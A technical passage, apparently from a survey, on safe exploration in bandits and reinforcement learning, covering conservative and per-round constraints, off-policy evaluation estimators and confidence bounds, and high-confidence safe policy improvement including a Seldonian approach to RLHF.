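leaving out logarithmic factors. In the clinic, τ − c₀ is 0.1. If r₀ is 0.5, the constraint multiplies the usual bound by six. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of two terms, one of order d√T and the other of order (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)². If the gap between the safe action's cost and the limit is as small as about 1/√T, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of users, so the learner may never improve much on the safe action.

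The multiplier adapts UCB's optimism to a restricted set of actions. A standard UCB algorithm keeps exploring because its optimistic estimate for the best action is always at least as high as that action's true reward. Here the best action may lie outside the permitted set, so the learner could settle for something worse. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore widen the confidence intervals for reward, by a factor of 11 in the clinic example, but leave those for cost unchanged. Permitted blends that give more weight to the best action then have optimistic estimates high enough for the learner to keep testing the edge of the set.

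### Why the learner needs somewhere safe to start

Limiting harm in every round requires a known safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first user, before there are any data. The learner doesn't need the action's exact cost and reward in advance, because it can estimate them by repeating the action.

Knowing one safe action isn't enough to let the learner test others safely. In the running example, the five options are unrelated, so the learner can test an alternative only by showing it to someone, which may break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the problem therefore has no solution if each action must meet the limit with high probability. The service would have to show the default forever and never find the 60% option.

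A learner can get around this in two ways. It can use structure that links the options, such as the straight line in the clinic example, or it can choose between options at random. Suppose the default succeeds 50% of the time and each user must have an expected success rate of at least 45%. The learner can show the default with probability 90% and an untested option with probability 10%. Even if the untested option never works, each user's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that a learner can meet this weaker constraint even when the options are unrelated, with the same multiplier in the regret bound.

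The lottery treats users equally before the draw. Afterwards, one in ten gets an untested option, just as in the opening phase of Conservative UCB. Unlike Conservative UCB, the lottery prevents the learner from saving up untested rounds and imposing them all on the same thousand people.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* relies on the problem's structure in a harder case, where the learner never observes the constrained quantity directly and has to infer it from the losses. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first chooses at random from a small set of actions that would be safe under any parameters the designers consider possible. It then chooses optimistically among the actions it estimates to be safe.

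If the best action is strictly inside the limit, and the designers know by how much, the random phase can be short and regret is of order √T. If the best action is exactly on the limit, or nobody knows the distance, the random phase must be longer and the regret bound rises to order T^(2/3). For a million users, this raises the bound from 1,000 to 10,000, before constants and logarithms. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in this case. It also offers a variant that estimates the distance while exploring and ends the random phase early if it can. This variant did better in simulation but has no separate proof.

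SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, doesn't need the straight line. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that treats similar actions as likely to have similar results, and works outwards from actions already known to be safe. SafeOpt is guaranteed to converge, but there is no proven bound on its regret along the way. Like other methods that expand a safe set step by step, it cannot cross a band of unsafe actions to reach a better region.

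### A minimum reward for every user

The same approach works when the limit is a floor on reward rather than a ceiling on cost. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, the learner has a separate exploration budget in each round, equal to the difference between the baseline's guaranteed reward and the floor, and can't carry any of it over. The algorithm, SEGE, uses the budget by blending a safe action with a random one. In the paper's simulation, the floor was 80% of the baseline's reward, which allowed the random action to make up 22.4% of each blend. As its estimates improve, SEGE uses better safe actions in the blend and more often plays the action that looks best, if that action passes the safety check.

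The simulation compared SEGE with CLUCB, the linear algorithm that protects only the running total. CLUCB went below the floor early in learning, while SEGE stayed above it throughout all 250 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, but its growth slowed as SEGE needed fewer exploratory blends.

A floor in every round also implies a floor on the total if the failure probabilities of the rounds add up to no more than δ. SEGE keeps the sum within δ by allowing a smaller failure probability in each successive round. At δ = 10%, the first round may fail with a probability of about 6%, and the hundredth with a probability of about 0.0006%. This reduction widens the confidence intervals relatively little, because their width depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm.

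*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets the floor at (1 − α) times the baseline's expected reward and shows that the learner needs conservative blends in only about log T rounds, whereas the bound for SEGE was of order √T. The log T bound also contains the factor 1/α⁴, however, so halving the tolerated loss multiplies it by 16, while the corresponding term in Wu and colleagues' bound for the running total only doubles. These are upper bounds for different settings, so the actual difference may be smaller, but in simulation a smaller α did lead to higher regret.

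In reinforcement learning, a round is often an episode, such as one pupil's course of lessons. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require the expected total reward to stay above a floor in each episode. The learner can't use good results with one pupil to offset an expected reward below the floor for another, so it has to divide each episode between caution and exploration.

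The StepMix algorithm considers policies that follow the trusted curriculum for the first few lessons and then switch to the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates. It calculates a lower confidence bound for each switching point and finds the earliest one that meets the floor. For example, if the floor is 0.45 and the lower bounds are 0.47 for switching after lesson 7 and 0.43 for switching after lesson 6, StepMix mixes the two policies equally, giving a lower bound of exactly 0.45. As the estimates improve, the switch comes earlier, until the learner can follow the new policy from the start.

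Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability, StepMix meets the floor in every episode, and that the main term of its regret is the same as without any constraint. The safety requirement only adds a term that barely grows with the number of episodes. The main part of this added term is proportional to Δ₀/(αμ₀)², where Δ₀ is the baseline's distance from the best policy and αμ₀ is the tolerated loss. In the running example, these are 0.1 and 0.05, so the expression equals 40. The matching expression from Yang and colleagues, for a limit on the running total, is about 13. By this measure, limiting harm in every episode adds about three times as much regret as limiting only the total.

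That is a much smaller penalty than the multiplier in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound, because the constraint and the goal now both favour higher reward. The best policy earns more than the baseline, so it is well above the floor, and once the learner has estimated it well enough, the constraint no longer restricts the learner's choices. When cost is separate from reward, the best permitted action is often exactly at the limit, as with the two-thirds blend in the clinic. The learner then has to keep choosing actions close to a limit whose position it knows only roughly.

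Li and colleagues also tested a simpler algorithm, EpsMix, which randomly picks either the baseline or the new policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. It has the same regret bound and learned slightly faster in their simulations. But its guarantee holds only on average over this random choice, so a pupil assigned the new policy may have an expected result below the floor.

Both algorithms can start from records instead of a known baseline. With enough records from an unknown but safe policy, the learner can derive a sufficiently safe starting policy. The number of recorded episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated loss.

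### From expected cost to what actually happens

All the limits so far apply to expected cost, but an action with a safe expected cost may still harm many people if its cost varies enough. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore limits the realised cost, which is the cost a user actually incurs. It requires each user's cost to be at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their model is dosing. A larger dose increases both the expected toxicity and its variation between patients. If g is the response to the chosen dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose and σ measures the random variation, then the dose is safe if

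g × (c + σ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose c = 0.4, σ = 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose, because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if the variation follows a normal distribution, about 31% of such patients would exceed the limit. With δ = 0.01, the formula permits a response of about half the maximum. About 0.1% of patients would then exceed the limit. This is well below the permitted 1% because the formula must hold for every distribution with equally thin tails.

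Because c is unknown, the learner uses the highest value consistent with the data, again combined with an optimistic estimate of benefit. Relying on estimates adds a second way for the guarantee to fail. The probability δ covers bad luck with a patient whose c the learner has bounded correctly. A separate probability, δ′, covers errors in the estimates, which may make the guarantee fail for many patients at once.

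Because δ applies to each round separately, the permitted violations add up. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 users, the guarantee still allows about 100 of them to exceed the limit. To be 99% sure that nobody does, the designers could set δ to one in a million. In the example, this lowers the permitted response from about 50% to about 34% of the maximum. That reduction seems small for a much stronger guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that extreme reactions are very rare. If they are more common than assumed, more patients could exceed the limit than δ allows.

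Dragazis and Pacchiano tested their algorithm against one that limits only expected cost. Their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for the other, depending on where they set the limit. These violations don't break the other algorithm's guarantee, which doesn't cover individual outcomes. The tests used synthetic data and records of battery charging, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. The method has not yet been tried on patients.

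The algorithm doesn't need a separate known safe action, because a zero dose is harmless in its model. That is true of toxicity, but leaving a patient untreated can do harm. The designers must also know the dose-response curve in advance, and it must have the same shape for everyone.

Regret is again of order d√T, and the bound doesn't depend on δ. Extra caution can still reduce the benefit to patients, but regret doesn't include this loss because it is measured against an ideal learner that knows every patient's parameters but obeys the same limit. If the limit halves the dose, it halves the benefit for both learners.

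The method also does not work for every service, because it requires a learner that can make an action milder. In the running example, a user either succeeds or fails, and even the default fails half of them. No option would give each user a 99% chance of success, so the learner can at most limit the chance of failure.

The table compares the limits by what they promise to a single user. High-probability promises also depend on the learner's confidence bounds being correct.

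| Type of limit | Promise to one user | Main assumptions | Cost in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum total reward | None | A baseline with stable rewards | A one-off addition to regret, which roughly doubles when α halves |
| Long-run cost budget | None; good rounds can offset bad ones | For average limits, usually a policy that stays below the limit | Depends on the method; often regret of order √T or more |
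| Cancellation-free budget | None, but the average overshoot per user shrinks over time | Accurate prediction models, a known margin m | Regret of order √T, divided by m |
| Stage-wise limit with a lottery | Expected cost within the limit before the draw | A known safe action | Regret of order √T, with a multiplier that grows as the safe action's cost nears the limit |
| Stage-wise limit on the chosen action | Expected cost of the action received within the limit | A known safe action, options that can be blended, a known form for costs | The same multiplier; without structure, no learning at all |
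| Minimum reward in every round or episode | Expected reward close to the baseline's or better | A safe baseline or records from one; linear rewards or a small number of states | An addition to regret that barely grows with T but rises steeply as the tolerated loss shrinks |
| Limit on realised cost | Actual cost within the limit with probability 1 − δ | A harmless zero dose, a known dose-response curve, thin-tailed variation | Regret of order √T, plus the benefit lost through smaller doses, which regret does not count |

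## How can a new policy be judged before users meet it?

Every limit in the table above applies to a learner that is already serving people. A service that chooses at random, and records the odds and outcome of each choice, can also use those records to judge a different policy without showing it to anyone. This is called off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the service in the running example has logged 10,000 visits. On each visit, it had a 5% chance of showing one particular alternative and otherwise showed the default. It showed the alternative 500 times, and the alternative succeeded 300 times. The owners want to know how a new policy that always shows the alternative would perform.

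### Reweighting the log

Each log entry holds the visitor's circumstances x, the action a, the reward r and the old policy's propensity for that action, h(a|x). The new policy would have chosen the same action with probability π(a|x). The importance weight of the entry is the ratio

w = π(a|x) / h(a|x),

and the estimate of the new policy's average reward is

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, give a one-line derivation. Take visitors in situation x, and let q(x,a) be the average reward of action a for them. Action a enters the log with probability h(a|x), and each such entry then contributes w × q(x,a) on average. Summed over all actions, the average contribution of a visit is

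Σ h(a|x) × [π(a|x) / h(a|x)] × q(x,a) = Σ π(a|x) × q(x,a).

The propensities cancel, and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn from these visitors. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, although it is too high in some logs and too low in others. The derivation requires correct propensities and future visitors who resemble the logged ones, but no theory of how visitors behave.

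In the example, the new policy shows the alternative with probability 1, so each of the 500 relevant visits has a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20 and all the others have a weight of 0. The estimate is 300 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.60.

### Less noise, or less trust in a model

The plain estimate is sensitive to how often the alternative happened to be chosen. If it had been chosen 550 times, with 330 successes, the success rate would still be 60%, but the estimate would be 330 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.66. The estimate can even exceed 1 if the alternative is chosen and succeeds often enough. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 330 × 20 / (550 × 20) = 0.60 again. It is slightly biased in small logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows, and the reduction in noise is usually worth the small bias.

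A model-based estimator uses predicted rewards instead of weights. The owners fit a model that predicts the reward of each action for each visitor, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. The estimate varies little from log to log, but any error in the model biases it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the size of this error generally can't be determined from the data. The model will also predict a reward for an action that nobody has ever tried.

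The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For each visit it takes

(predicted reward of the new policy) + w × (r − predicted reward of the logged action).

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 90% success rate for the alternative. Each of the 300 successes is 0.1 above the prediction and each of the 200 failures is 0.9 below it, so the differences sum to −150. The correction is −150 × 20 / 10,000 = −0.30, which brings the estimate back to 0.60.

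A good reward model also reduces the noise, because the weights now multiply only its prediction errors. With a prediction of 0.60, the standard error falls from 0.034 to 0.022. The method is called doubly robust because, when the propensities are also unknown and must be modeled, the estimate is right in large samples if either the reward model or the propensity model is right.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared these estimators on policies that treat a fixed share of a population, such as the fifth of customers most likely to respond to an offer. On datasets where the exact answer was known, the typical relative error was about 3% for the model-based and doubly robust estimators and nearly 6% for plain importance weighting. When Li substituted cruder outcome models, the model-based error on one synthetic dataset rose from 3.6%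 to 9.9%, worse than plain importance weighting, while the doubly robust error rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. An operator who isn't sure of the outcome model has good reason to prefer the doubly robust estimator.

### How low could the true value be?

The default policy succeeds 50% of the time, so the new policy's estimated 60% looks like a clear improvement. The owners still need a lower confidence bound, because the estimate comes from 500 visits and depends a good deal on chance. The bound varies greatly with the method used to compute it.

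3% of visits contribute 20 to the sum, and the rest contribute 0. The variance of the contributions is 0.03 × 20² − 0.60² = 11.64, so the standard error of their average is √(11.64 / 10,000) = 0.034. The table gives three standard bounds, each meant to hold with 95% probability (δ = 0.05).

| Bound | What it uses | Amount subtracted from 0.60 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | The observed variance and a bell curve | 1.645 × 0.034 = 0.056 | 0.54 |
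| Empirical Bernstein | The observed variance, plus an allowance for the range | √(2 × 11.64 × ln(2/δ) / 10,000) + 7 × 20 × ln(2/δ) / (3 × 9,999) = 0.093 + 0.017 | 0.49 |
| Hoeffding | Only the range, from 0 to 20 | 20 × √(ln(1/δ) / 20,000) = 0.245 | 0.36 |

If the owners release the policy only when the lower bound exceeds 0.50, the policy with the same 300 successes passes under the normal approximation and fails under the other two bounds. Those two bounds hold for a log of any size. The normal approximation is accurate only when the log is large and not dominated by a few weights. But Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use the approximation instead.

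Much of the loss comes from the weighting. Every visitor had the same 5% chance of getting the alternative, so the 500 who got it are a random sample of all visitors. The owners could ignore the weights and apply Hoeffding's bound to those 500 outcomes, which lie between 0 and 1. They would then subtract only √(ln(1/δ) / 1,000) = 0.055 and get a bound of about 0.545, with no approximation.

Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible weight, so it can fail when propensities differ between people. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000. With 10,000 patients, Hoeffding's bound would subtract about 12 from a success rate that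 can't exceed 1. Bounds that adapt to the observed variance do far better in this case, and the ones Waudby-Smith and colleagues designed don't require knowing the largest weight.

### No data, no estimate

All of this requires coverage, meaning the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same context. If h(a|x) is zero for such an action, the weight is undefined, and more logging under the old policy won't help.

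This rules out some of the learners described earlier. A UCB algorithm's choice is determined by its history, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude UCB logs from their method. Conservative UCB's logs have the same problem. Inverse gap weighting and Thompson sampling both give every option some chance of being chosen. Thompson sampling does this by picking each option with its current probability of being the best. An operator who expects to evaluate other policies later therefore has a reason to prefer a randomised learner, even if its regret bound is no better.

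To evaluate a new policy from logged data, the log has to cover only that policy. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes evaluation strictly easier than finding the best policy, which needs data along the best policy's path. The same log may be good enough for judging a modest change but useless for judging a radical one.

A logging policy can provide coverage and still produce a log with no examples of a treatment in some group. Suppose the high-risk group makes up 1% of the 10,000 patients in the trial above. Those 100 patients each had a 1/1,000 chance of the new treatment, so there is a 90% probability that none of them received it. The plain estimate then counts the group as if the treatment never works, which at least errs on the side of caution. The self-normalised estimate equals the estimate for the other patients alone. If the treatment harms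 high-risk patients, neither that estimate nor its observed variance will show the harm.

A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is roughly the number of visits that would be as informative if they had come from the new policy itself. In the running example it is 10,000² / (500 × 20²) = 500. For a more cautious policy that shows the alternative to half of all visitors and the default to the rest, the weights are 10 and about 0.53, and the effective sample size is 1,900. The closer the new policy stays to the old one, the more the log has to say about it.

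*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested methods on mixtures of data from the target policy and a very different one. Most methods got worse as the target policy's share of the data fell. Li varied how far the logging policy disagreed with the policy under evaluation. With the sharpest logging policies, the effective sample size fell from 56% of the log to 42% and then to 19% as disagreement grew. The share of test settings in which importance weighting was typically off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 13% to 32%. Li capped all weights at 50, so a few extremely large weights can't explain these failures.

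The effective sample size is better at comparing logs than at comparing policies on one log. When Li used it to rank 12 candidate evaluations within each log, the ranking ran in the right direction in only 58% of logs. The threshold for concern also differed between datasets, so a value that is safe for one service may not be safe for another. The measure is computed from the propensities, so errors in them make it less reliable.

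### Why long interactions are harder

The weight of a sequence of decisions is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a tutoring system has been choosing between two exercises at random in every lesson, and a new policy prescribes one of them each time. A pupil's record helps evaluate the new policy only if the random choices matched the policy's choices in every lesson. After ten lessons, one pupil in 1,024 has a matching record, so 10,000 records contain about ten such pupils, each with a weight of 1,024. After 20 lessons, there is about a 1% chance that the log contains even one.

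Small differences also compound. If the new policy favours one exercise 60 to 40, each lesson multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. Over 100 lessons it grows by a factor of about 50, which reduces 10,000 pupils to an effective sample of about 200.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by using only the weights up to lesson 3 for the reward in lesson 3, since later choices can't affect that reward. The doubly robust estimator also extends to sequences. Jiang and Li apply the correction at the last step, treat the result as part of the reward of the step before, and work back to the start. A good model then removes the noise from the old policy's random choices, but not the noise in rewards and in how pupils develop, which the weights still multiply.

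A better formula won't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Jiang and Li studied the hardest case, where the evaluator assumes nothing except that decisions and outcomes are discrete. They proved that the doubly robust estimator can, in certain scenarios, match the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can achieve. To do much better, an evaluator has to know more about the process.

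If the process has a small number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, an evaluator can pool data from pupils who reached the same state by different routes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a "plug-in" estimator that does this. It averages the outcomes observed for each state and action in the last step, uses those averages to value the step before, and continues backwards. For large logs, its variance is a sum over steps. Each term contains the squared ratio of how often the two policies reach the same state and take the same action there, but no product of weights over the whole history. If the exercises barely affect which states pupils reach, that ratio is about 2 in every lesson of the tutoring example, so ten lessons add ten moderate terms, whereas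 importance weighting has a factor of 1,024.

Most real systems have far too many states for this, so designers describe states by features. One might hope that a log with good coverage of the features would be enough. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that it isn't. They assumed that the expected future reward of every policy is an exactly linear function of d known features, and that the logs cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, for any evaluation algorithm there is an environment in which it needs on the order of

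(d/2)^H

samples to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error with probability 0.9, where H is the number of steps. With ten features and ten steps, that is almost 10 million samples before constants. With 20 steps it is about 95 trillion.

With a single step, the same assumptions are enough for ordinary least squares to work. With several steps, the estimate for each step uses the estimate for the next, and an error can grow by a constant factor each time it moves back a step. This can happen even in small environments, since those in the proof have two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. The logs cover every direction of the feature space but not every situation that the new policy would reach.

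This is a worst-case result, and a given tutoring system may be much easier to evaluate. According to Wang, Foster and Kakade, the difficulty can be avoided if the logged data are close to what the new policy would produce, or if the features satisfy much stronger conditions. An operator can keep the data close by changing the policy in small steps, but the feature conditions are hard to check from the log.

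### Logs from a learner that keeps changing

So far we have assumed that the old policy is fixed, but an online learner changes its behaviour in response to results while it is producing the log. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals in two ways.

The first is a bias that arises because a learner stops collecting data on an option after bad luck but continues after good luck. The unlucky runs that Fan and Glynn studied have the same cause. For example, an option might work for half of all users, and a crude learner might try it on one user, then on a second only if the first try succeeds. The recorded success rate would be 0% in half of all runs, 50% in a quarter and 100% in a quarter. The average would be 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Real learners are less crude, but the bias works the same way.

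The other problem is that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the owners check at 10,000 visits, find the result inconclusive, collect more data and check again. Each extra check increases the chance that random variation will lead them to a wrong conclusion. With five evenly spaced checks, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of about 14%.

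Importance weights solve the first problem, as long as each visit's weight uses the propensity that applied at that moment. The expected contribution of the next visit then equals the new policy's true value, whatever happened before. To solve the second, the owners need a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value at once. They can then check the results after every visit and stop whenever they like.

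Karampatziakis and colleagues build a confidence interval from imaginary bets. To test whether the new policy's value could be v, a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets before each visit that the contribution wr will exceed v. With a stake of λ, the visit multiplies the money by 1 + λ(wr − v). If v is the true value, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the money reaches 20, the owners can therefore reject v. The values that are not rejected form the interval.

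In the running example, take v = 0.50 and a stake of 0.01. Each of the 300 successes multiplies the money by 1.195, and each of the other 9,700 visits multiplies it by 0.995. The sceptic ends with

1.195^300 × 0.995^9,700 ≈ 124 units,

so the owners can reject 0.50. The same stake rejects everything up to about 0.52. This lower bound is higher than the empirical Bernstein bound, and it needs neither a bell curve nor a fixed sample size.

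The sceptic must set the stake before seeing the visit. Any stake chosen that way gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes the bound loose. With a stake of 0.02, the sceptic would have ended with only 3.7 units, too little to reject 0.50. The algorithm in the paper adjusts its stakes as data come in. Across 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 observations each, the share of its 95% intervals that contained the truth approached 95% from above, so the intervals were safe without being much wider than necessary.

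Karampatziakis and colleagues also compared the method with an A/B test, in which a service shows both policies to randomly chosen users. On image-recognition data converted into a bandit problem, the better policy led by about 17 percentage points. At δ = 1%, the confidence sequence needed 657 logged observations to establish this, while the A/B test needed 440, half of them under each policy. The log-based test was slower, but it would not have exposed any users to a worse candidate.

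That first construction assumed a fixed logging policy. Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved that the approach also works when the logging policy changes with the data, and added doubly robust corrections that narrow the intervals when rewards are easy to predict. They allow the population and the rewards to drift, provided that the learner's own actions don't cause the drift. In one simulation with an abrupt change after 1,000 visits, the simple betting intervals missed the true average, while a version built for changing values tracked it. That average covers only the visits so far, so if conditions have changed, the new policy may perform quite differently for future visitors.

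### Judging the worst outcomes

A policy can raise the average and still make the worst outcomes worse. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend importance weighting from the average to the whole distribution of outcomes. Their estimate of the probability that an outcome under the new policy is at most y is

F(y) = (sum of the weights of all records with an outcome of at most y) / n.

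For example, suppose the 10,000 records come from patients who each had a 5% chance of getting a new treatment, and 25 of the 500 treated patients later had a health score below 20. The estimated share of patients who would score below 20 if everyone got the treatment is 25 × (1/0.05) / 10,000 = 5%.

The choice of bound matters even more when outcomes are rare. The 95% upper limit on the share of cases with the rare outcome is 6.6% with the normal approximation, 9.4% with the empirical Bernstein bound, and 29% with Hoeffding's bound. A clinic that wants to keep the share below 10% would approve the treatment using either of the first two limits but reject it using Hoeffding's.

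Chandak and colleagues cover the whole distribution by computing such limits at several values of y and dividing the failure probability among them. The true curve never falls as y rises, so limits at a few points also restrict it everywhere between them. Together, the limits form a band that contains the entire curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The clinic can then find the worst curve that fits within the band and use it to bound the median, any other quantile, or the average outcome of the worst 5% of patients. All these bounds hold at the same time, so the clinic can use as many as it likes.

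The method has the same limits as importance weighting. It needs the logged propensities and enough coverage, and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also estimates how bad the worst outcomes are without identifying who suffers them.

Other methods evaluate a new policy for smaller groups or individuals. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) constructs intervals for an individual user's reward under a new policy. These intervals must account for differences between people as well as estimation error, so they stay wide however large the log. A clinic with a million records may know a treatment's average effect almost exactly and still be unable to predict with much precision how the next patient will respond.

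### How often do the intervals contain the truth?

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Researchers can test this only if they know the true value, so they mostly use simulated or partly simulated data.

In Li's benchmark, the model-based estimator's nominal 95% intervals contained the exact value in only 89% of cases, because they leave out part of the uncertainty about the model. The rate for importance weighting also fell to 89% in the settings that Li's screen for poor coverage had flagged. So even with correct propensities, an operator who expects the intervals to miss the exact value 5% of the time may face a miss rate of 11% where the logged data are sparsest.

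A newer approach supplements small logs with synthetic data from a generative model. Because synthetic records may be biased, *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses real records to measure the gap between the generated and actual results and correct for it, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects its reward model. In tests on inventory management, robot control, sepsis treatment and a set of real hospital records, its confidence intervals consistently contained the true values, unlike those of earlier methods for combining real and synthetic data. They were also at least as narrow as the best intervals based on real data alone.

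Results for adaptive learners seem to conflict at first. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that, in 2,500 simulations with logs from a learner that changed during data collection, a new method and two existing doubly robust methods with weights adjusted for adaptive data all came close to their nominal levels. But in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods, including one of those two adjusted methods, often fell well short of a nominal 90%.

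The difference is that the adjusted methods are designed to evaluate a fixed new policy, while Praharaj and colleagues wanted the average reward of a policy that itself learns. Such a policy's choice for user 500 depends on the responses of the first 499. Its average reward is often more relevant to the operator of an online learner, because the next users will meet a policy that is still learning. Importance weighting is badly suited to estimating this average, because it has to treat the whole run as one long sequence, with a weight for every user.

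Praharaj and colleagues instead use the log to estimate each option's reward distribution, run the learner thousands of times in a simulator built from those estimates, and widen the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. In one test, they predicted how Thompson sampling would perform over 250 calls, using data from a trial in Uganda that had randomly assigned three financial incentives for completing a phone survey. The simulation-based intervals had accurate coverage, while the coverage of every standard method they compared was significantly too low. In their other experiments, the new intervals were generally wider than the standard ones, as one would expect if the standard ones were too narrow.

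If the logs come from an adaptive learner, the proof holds only when every option always had at least a minimum probability of being chosen. The proof also covers only learners that treat all users alike. Praharaj and colleagues think the approach could extend to personalised policies and to actions with lasting effects, but they have not yet shown this.

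## When may an update be released?

An operator who has an estimate and a lower bound must still decide whether to release the new policy. Under safe policy improvement, the baseline stays in use unless the new policy passes a safety test. The difficulty is that the new policy usually comes from searching the same log that will be used to test it.

A safety test with δ = 5% passes a bad policy at most 5% of the time. If the operator tests two bad policies and releases whichever passes, the probability of a mistake can reach 10%. A search through thousands of policies can easily find a bad one that passes by luck.

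### Separate data for choosing and testing

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this problem by setting aside data for a single test. Their method works as follows:

1. The operator chooses δ and a minimum performance, typically the baseline's estimated reward.
2. The algorithm puts a fifth of the records into a training set and the rest into a test set.
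3. It searches the training set for one candidate policy. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower confidence bound that the test set would give. Among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. It computes the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set.
5. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

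The test set does not influence the choice of candidate, so the bounds for a policy fixed in advance apply. A poor search does not weaken the guarantee, but it will produce candidates that fail the test.

The split makes the test harder to pass. In the running example, it leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 logged visits for testing. If the alternative again succeeds for 60% of the users who got it, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of about 0.54, and the candidate passes. The empirical Bernstein bound falls from 0.49 on the full log to about 0.475, further below the required 0.50.

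Thomas and colleagues offer three versions of the test. The first is exact and uses a concentration inequality similar to the empirical Bernstein bound. The second, Student's t-test, treats the average reweighted reward as approximately normal. The third, a bootstrap, estimates the distribution of that average by resampling the records. They call the last two "semi-safe" because both rest on a false but reasonable assumption.

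The exact test is much stricter than necessary. On simulated data with a heavy upper tail, it made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size, although an error rate of 5% was acceptable. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the exact test allowed an improvement to be released after 900 recorded episodes. A more careful search for candidates reduced this to 400.

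The digital-marketing experiment used real data from a Fortune 20 company. The policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, and the algorithm attempted an update after every batch of 50 to 500 episodes. Over about 3,000 episodes, the bootstrap version improved the policy soonest and the exact version last. No version released a policy worse than the initial one. But each version ran only ten times, and even if 5% of runs contained an error, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten. The Mountain Car results are stronger evidence, with error rates below 0.6% over 100 runs of each version.

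The same procedure can protect quantities other than reward. In 2019, Philip Thomas and others generalised it into the Seldonian framework, in which the operator defines unacceptable behaviour through a function g. This function is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, so g could be the complaint rate minus 5%. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The designers don't need to know the distribution of the data. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returns a solution meets the condition. If the existing policy has an 8% complaint rate, users will continue to get that policy after a failed test.

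Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. They train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harmfulness, each on separate human comparisons of answers. They then adjust the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a limit. They inflate the margin because training repeatedly evaluates the language model on the same prompts, which makes it look safer than it is. Finally, they test the language model on held-out prompts to decide whether it passes.

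For example, suppose the limit is zero, the average harm score on 1,000 held-out prompts is −0.10, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The upper 95% bound from the t-test is −0.10 + 1.65 × 2/√1,000 = 0.004, so the model fails. With the same average and standard deviation on 2,000 prompts, the bound would be −0.03 and the model would pass.

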